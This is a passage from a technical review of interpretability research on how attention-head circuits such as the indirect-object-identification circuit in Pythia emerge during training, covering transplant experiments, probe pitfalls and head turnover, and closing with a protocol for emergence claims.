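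These curves show that the head changed as the model recovered, but not that its change could produce a recovery. A weight transplant tests this. Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the low point and left the rest of the early model alone. The early model then ran normally on the prompts, with these logit differences:

| Model | Low point | With the transplanted head | End of training | Share of the gap closed |
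|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% |

Transplanting one head's later weights into each early model was enough to make it prefer the correct name on average. Transplanting the later weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed between −5 and 11 percent of the gap, so the benefit depends on which heads are transplanted. In Pythia 410M, adding eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 68 to 88 percent.

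The early version of head 8.9 also differed from the final one in more than strength. In Pythia 160M, multiplying its output by 16 only moved the logit difference from −0.75 to −0.54. This makes sense because the head barely attended to S2, so its output had little information about the repeated name to amplify.

The transplant also shows that the layers from step 2,000 were already supplying much of what the finished head needed, because its queries and keys could locate S2 in the residual stream those layers wrote. A failed transplant would have been harder to interpret, because the early layers might have stored the same information in a different direction. The successful transplant shows that the head's learned weights could produce much of the recovery. But it creates a hybrid model that never existed during training, so the actual recovery may have depended on other changes as well.

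### From one run to other runs

The low point recurred when Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more runs of Pythia 160M with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in every run, with minimums from 15 to 36 percent. New names, new sentence templates and two-token names gave the same result.

In the separately trained copy of Pythia 160M, replacing the copying heads raised the logit difference by only 0.18, less than a quarter of the effect in the official model. The selected heads were also much closer to the matched groups in that copy, at 0.32 compared with up to 0.316. A study of the official model alone would have made the copying heads look more distinctive than they are in general.

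The same order of events appeared in two GPT-2 models from independent runs. At step 1,500, information about the repetition was already pushing both models toward the wrong name, while the heads that would later suppress that name had almost no effect. But the head that later suppressed it was 10.10 in one run and 10.7 in the other. The effect of the S2 patch also changed sign in OLMo 1B, although it was only 0.04 at the early checkpoint.

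Other tasks gave mixed results. When the three main Pythia models had to name a later year, replacing the information about the starting year helped all three at step 1,000 but hurt them at the end of training. Pythia 410M was already right on 55 percent of these prompts at step 1,000, so the effect can reverse even when accuracy doesn't start below chance. For subject-verb agreement, the corresponding patch had a small positive effect throughout training.

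Nobody has shown why copying comes first in Pythia. Dahiya and Blondin trained ten tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. The answer was usually the last symbol, but it was the middle one when the last symbol repeated the first. All ten models fell below chance on the rarer sequences before learning them, so a common copying rule with a rare exception is enough to produce a dip below chance. It is less clear whether ordinary text has the same effect. Two small models trained only on web text came to assign a higher probability to the repeated name than to the right one, but neither developed Pythia's strong preference for the right name.

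The full account, with copying heads and a later suppressing head, covers only Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. The official checkpoints are also too far apart to show the exact order of some changes.

Similar caution applies to other circuits. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) studied concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names rather than single tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept induction heads had scored highly for copying single tokens earlier in training, which suggests that their concept-copying role grew out of the token-copying one. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

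### Information that a probe can find

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. If it can predict a property, such as whether a name has occurred before, the vectors contain information about that property. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the IOI study, reported that a linear probe at S2 detected repeated names with 99 percent accuracy during the dip in Pythia 160M, when IOI accuracy was 41 percent. These results alone do not establish that the model had learned to detect repetition but not yet to act on it.

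However, a probe on the untrained model was already right about 89 percent of the time. Even random attention mixes some information from earlier positions into S2, and a trained probe can use it. Training the model cut the probe's errors from about 11 percent to 1 percent. But most of what the probe could detect was there before training, so the 99 percent figure is a poor measure of what training had added by the low point.

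A probe also can't show what the model does with the information. Dahiya and Blondin found the direction at S2 that best separated repeated from new names and subtracted increasing amounts of it at the low point. Accuracy fell from 32 to 23 percent, while removing random directions barely changed it. If this direction had caused the wrong preference, removing it should have raised accuracy. The model apparently did use the information, which already slightly favored the right name while the copying heads favored the wrong one.

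The problem also affects finished models and methods other than probes. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested heads in three finished models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen, removing five heads damaged answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the most important head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. A probe could also read information about the task from the selected heads.

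This head seems to carry general context rather than an instruction to add. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. It rose more, by 1.34, when the output came from another subtraction prompt. Some other part of the model may still carry an instruction to add, and the full set of controls covered only about half of the combinations of model and task. But the result does show that a head can pass three common tests and still have a different role from the one they suggest.

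### From depth order to learning order

The IOI heads show that a circuit does not always form in the order in which it runs, even though later heads depend on earlier ones. Seven of the 21 copying heads in Pythia 160M are in layers 9 to 11, after the suppressing head in layer 8. All seven passed the test for harmful heads at a checkpoint where the suppressing head was still almost inactive.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues studied the order in a simplified two-layer model in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). They generated sequences from the letter statistics of Shakespeare's plays, but in each sequence they gave each of a few letters a fixed successor, chosen at random for that sequence. The model could predict these successors only by looking back at earlier examples, and it learned an induction circuit to do so.

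The model learned the circuit from the top down. The second layer first learned to turn attended letters into predictions, while its attention was still spread evenly over the sequence. The heads learned where to attend only after that. Muşat and colleagues derived the same order for a similar task.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) found that attention lagged behind the output layer at the start of learning on several other artificial tasks, although the lag was very short on one. When the researchers trained the attention first, it barely changed on two tasks, and training the output layer afterward could not make up for this.

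Other studies found that layers develop in different orders. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), the first layer's attention weights approached their final values sooner than those of later layers. This measure can mislead, though, because a layer whose weights barely change from their random starting values will look close to its final state from the beginning. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared heads in three layers of Pythia 1.4B. The heads in the middle layer became different from one another sooner than those in the early and late layers.

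Even heads in the same layer can form at very different points in training. Wang and colleagues used the refined local learning coefficient to study a two-layer language model in which one of the two induction heads developed several thousand steps after the other.

### From today's heads to yesterday's

The studies of head turnover showed that the heads in a finished circuit may not be the ones that first performed its task. Choosing which heads to track from a single checkpoint can therefore distort a comparison across all checkpoints.

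*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined, over the course of post-training, how often models change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt contains a misleading hint. At each checkpoint, the researchers picked the head within a fixed range of layers that attended most to the hint. That head's attention to the hinted answer closely tracked how often the model changed its answer, with a correlation of 0.96 over 15 checkpoints. When they instead chose one head in the base model and used it at every checkpoint, the correlation was −0.47 over 10 checkpoints.

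Someone using only the fixed head might have concluded that attention to the hint was unrelated to giving in, or even protected against it. The high correlation also calls for some caution, because it comes mostly from the difference between base models and their tuned versions.

Tracing head 8.9 backward shows when that head began to suppress the repeated name, but it can similarly miss a different head that did so for a while and then stopped. Dahiya and Blondin reduced this risk by also following a group of 14 or 15 suppressing heads. In the separately trained copy, the copying heads had a clearly harmful effect by step 1,800, while the suppressing group did not clearly help until step 6,000. But they chose this group at the end of training too, so it would leave out any head that suppressed the name only temporarily.

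A head that has no effect at one checkpoint may have mattered earlier. The copying heads did much less harm as the models recovered, and in the official Pythia 160M they eventually began, as a group, to help the right answer. Removing them from the finished model would give the wrong impression of what they did at step 2,000.

A single checkpoint also fails to show that some function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. A low induction score in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that a head was never an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change, where a function vector head becomes an induction head.

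### When a finished model is a good guide

Studying finished models can still help us understand training. Tigges and colleagues found that once the IOI circuit had formed in Pythia, its main steps stayed the same even as its heads changed. If someone finds in a finished model that Name Movers depend on S-Inhibition heads, the same description will probably fit a checkpoint from halfway through training.

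The two IOI studies agree on an important part of the mature mechanism, since head 8.9 works like the copy-suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia. Their findings about training are also compatible, because they cover different periods. Stability is measured only once all types of heads are present, but the low point comes while the suppressing head is still almost inactive.

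Tigges and colleagues suggest that analyzing a model at one point in training may offer insights into earlier and later phases. Their evidence supports this from the circuit's formation onward. Researchers can use the finished circuit to choose which heads to test at earlier checkpoints, but it can't show what the model was doing before the circuit formed.

### A protocol for claims about emergence

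A claim that a circuit emerged during a certain stretch of training would be much stronger with the following checks:

1. Say whether the claim concerns an attention pattern, a causal effect or the model's behavior. Measure it in the untrained model, at several checkpoints during the change and at the end. The "Tokyo" prediction that came and went in Pythia-70M shows why two checkpoints are not enough.
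2. Search for the relevant heads again at every checkpoint, using different prompts from those in the final test. Also follow the earliest and the final heads through the whole run.
3. Use the same intervention at every checkpoint and report the raw change in the logit difference, including its sign. An average of absolute effects would have hidden the reversal at S2.
4. Compare each patch with random vectors of the same length, and each group of heads with similar heads from the same layers.
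5. Report a probe's accuracy on the untrained model. Then remove the direction it found and check whether the answer changes.
6. Before crediting a recovery to one head, transplant its later weights into the earlier model and do the same with other heads as a control. Changing the head during training, for example by freezing it, would be a more direct test.
7. Give the date as the interval between two checkpoints, and repeat the main measurements in several training runs. Report separately whether the runs share the behavior, the order of events and the particular heads.
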